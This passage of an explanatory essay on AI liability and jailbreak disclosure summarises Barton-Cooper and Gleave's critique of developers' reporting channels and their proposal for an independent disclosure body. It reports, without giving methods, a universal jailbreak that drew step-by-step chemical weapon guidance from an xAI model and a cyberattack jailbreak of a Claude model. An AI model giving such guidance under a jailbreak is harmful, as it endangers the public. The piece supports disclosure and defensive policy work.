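An exclusion leaves the loss with the customer. A large bank might demand a higher liability cap or evidence from independent tests. A smaller company has less bargaining power and may deploy less AI instead. Suppose an agent would save it $500,000 a year but has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is only $200,000, so the agent is worth having on average. But if an uninsured $10 million loss would bankrupt the company, its managers may sensibly refuse to deploy the agent.

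The developer then loses a sale, which gives it a commercial reason to improve the model. That reason is weaker if the customer restricts the agent and still pays for it, or if managers don't notice the exclusion until after an attack.

### Researchers often have nowhere to report a jailbreak

Courts, insurers and buyers need to know how easily attackers can exploit a model. Outside researchers find many of the weaknesses, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that these researchers often have no safe way to report them. Gleave set out the profit argument in 2023 and runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

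They say OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both use bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement and let the developer grade the result by rules the researcher can't see. The agreement can prevent the researcher from ever publishing the finding, even after the developer has fixed the problem. It may also prevent them from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

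Some secrecy is justified, because a criminal could use a published jailbreak before the developer blocks it. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave think permanent secrecy mostly protects the developer's reputation. It also gives insurers a misleading sample, since they may hear that a model survived a contest but not about the jailbreaks that worked.

Other developers' security programmes exclude jailbreaks altogether. Google refers people to the feedback buttons in its products, where they can't explain the method and get no confirmation that anyone has read the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

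Liability may be making this worse, because a developer that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew about the weakness, which could help a victim prove negligence later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives developers a reason to ignore reports, though they don't show that any particular developer did so for this reason. They also show that developers care about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm linked to advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI later withdrew some of its support after public criticism.

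A law could reduce this problem by protecting developers that respond promptly to credible reports and penalising those that ignore them. The EU's presumption against companies that withhold evidence may also help, although it does little if a company never investigated and so has no evidence to withhold.

Outside pressure has already changed how Anthropic handles reports of some jailbreaks. After the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 because of a cyberattack jailbreak, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting them. Anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons, for which Anthropic still uses the restrictive programme. Both kinds of misuse mostly harm outsiders, so government attention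 probably explains the difference better than lost sales do.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports of jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard and pass them to every affected developer. Researchers would keep a finding secret for a limited time while developers fixed it, and could then publish it. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks people found in each model, how serious they were and how long the developer took to fix them. An insurer could use those figures to set premiums, and a customer could ask for them before signing a contract.

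Since 1988, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs among the affected companies. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same system. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can still choose not to respond to the reports.
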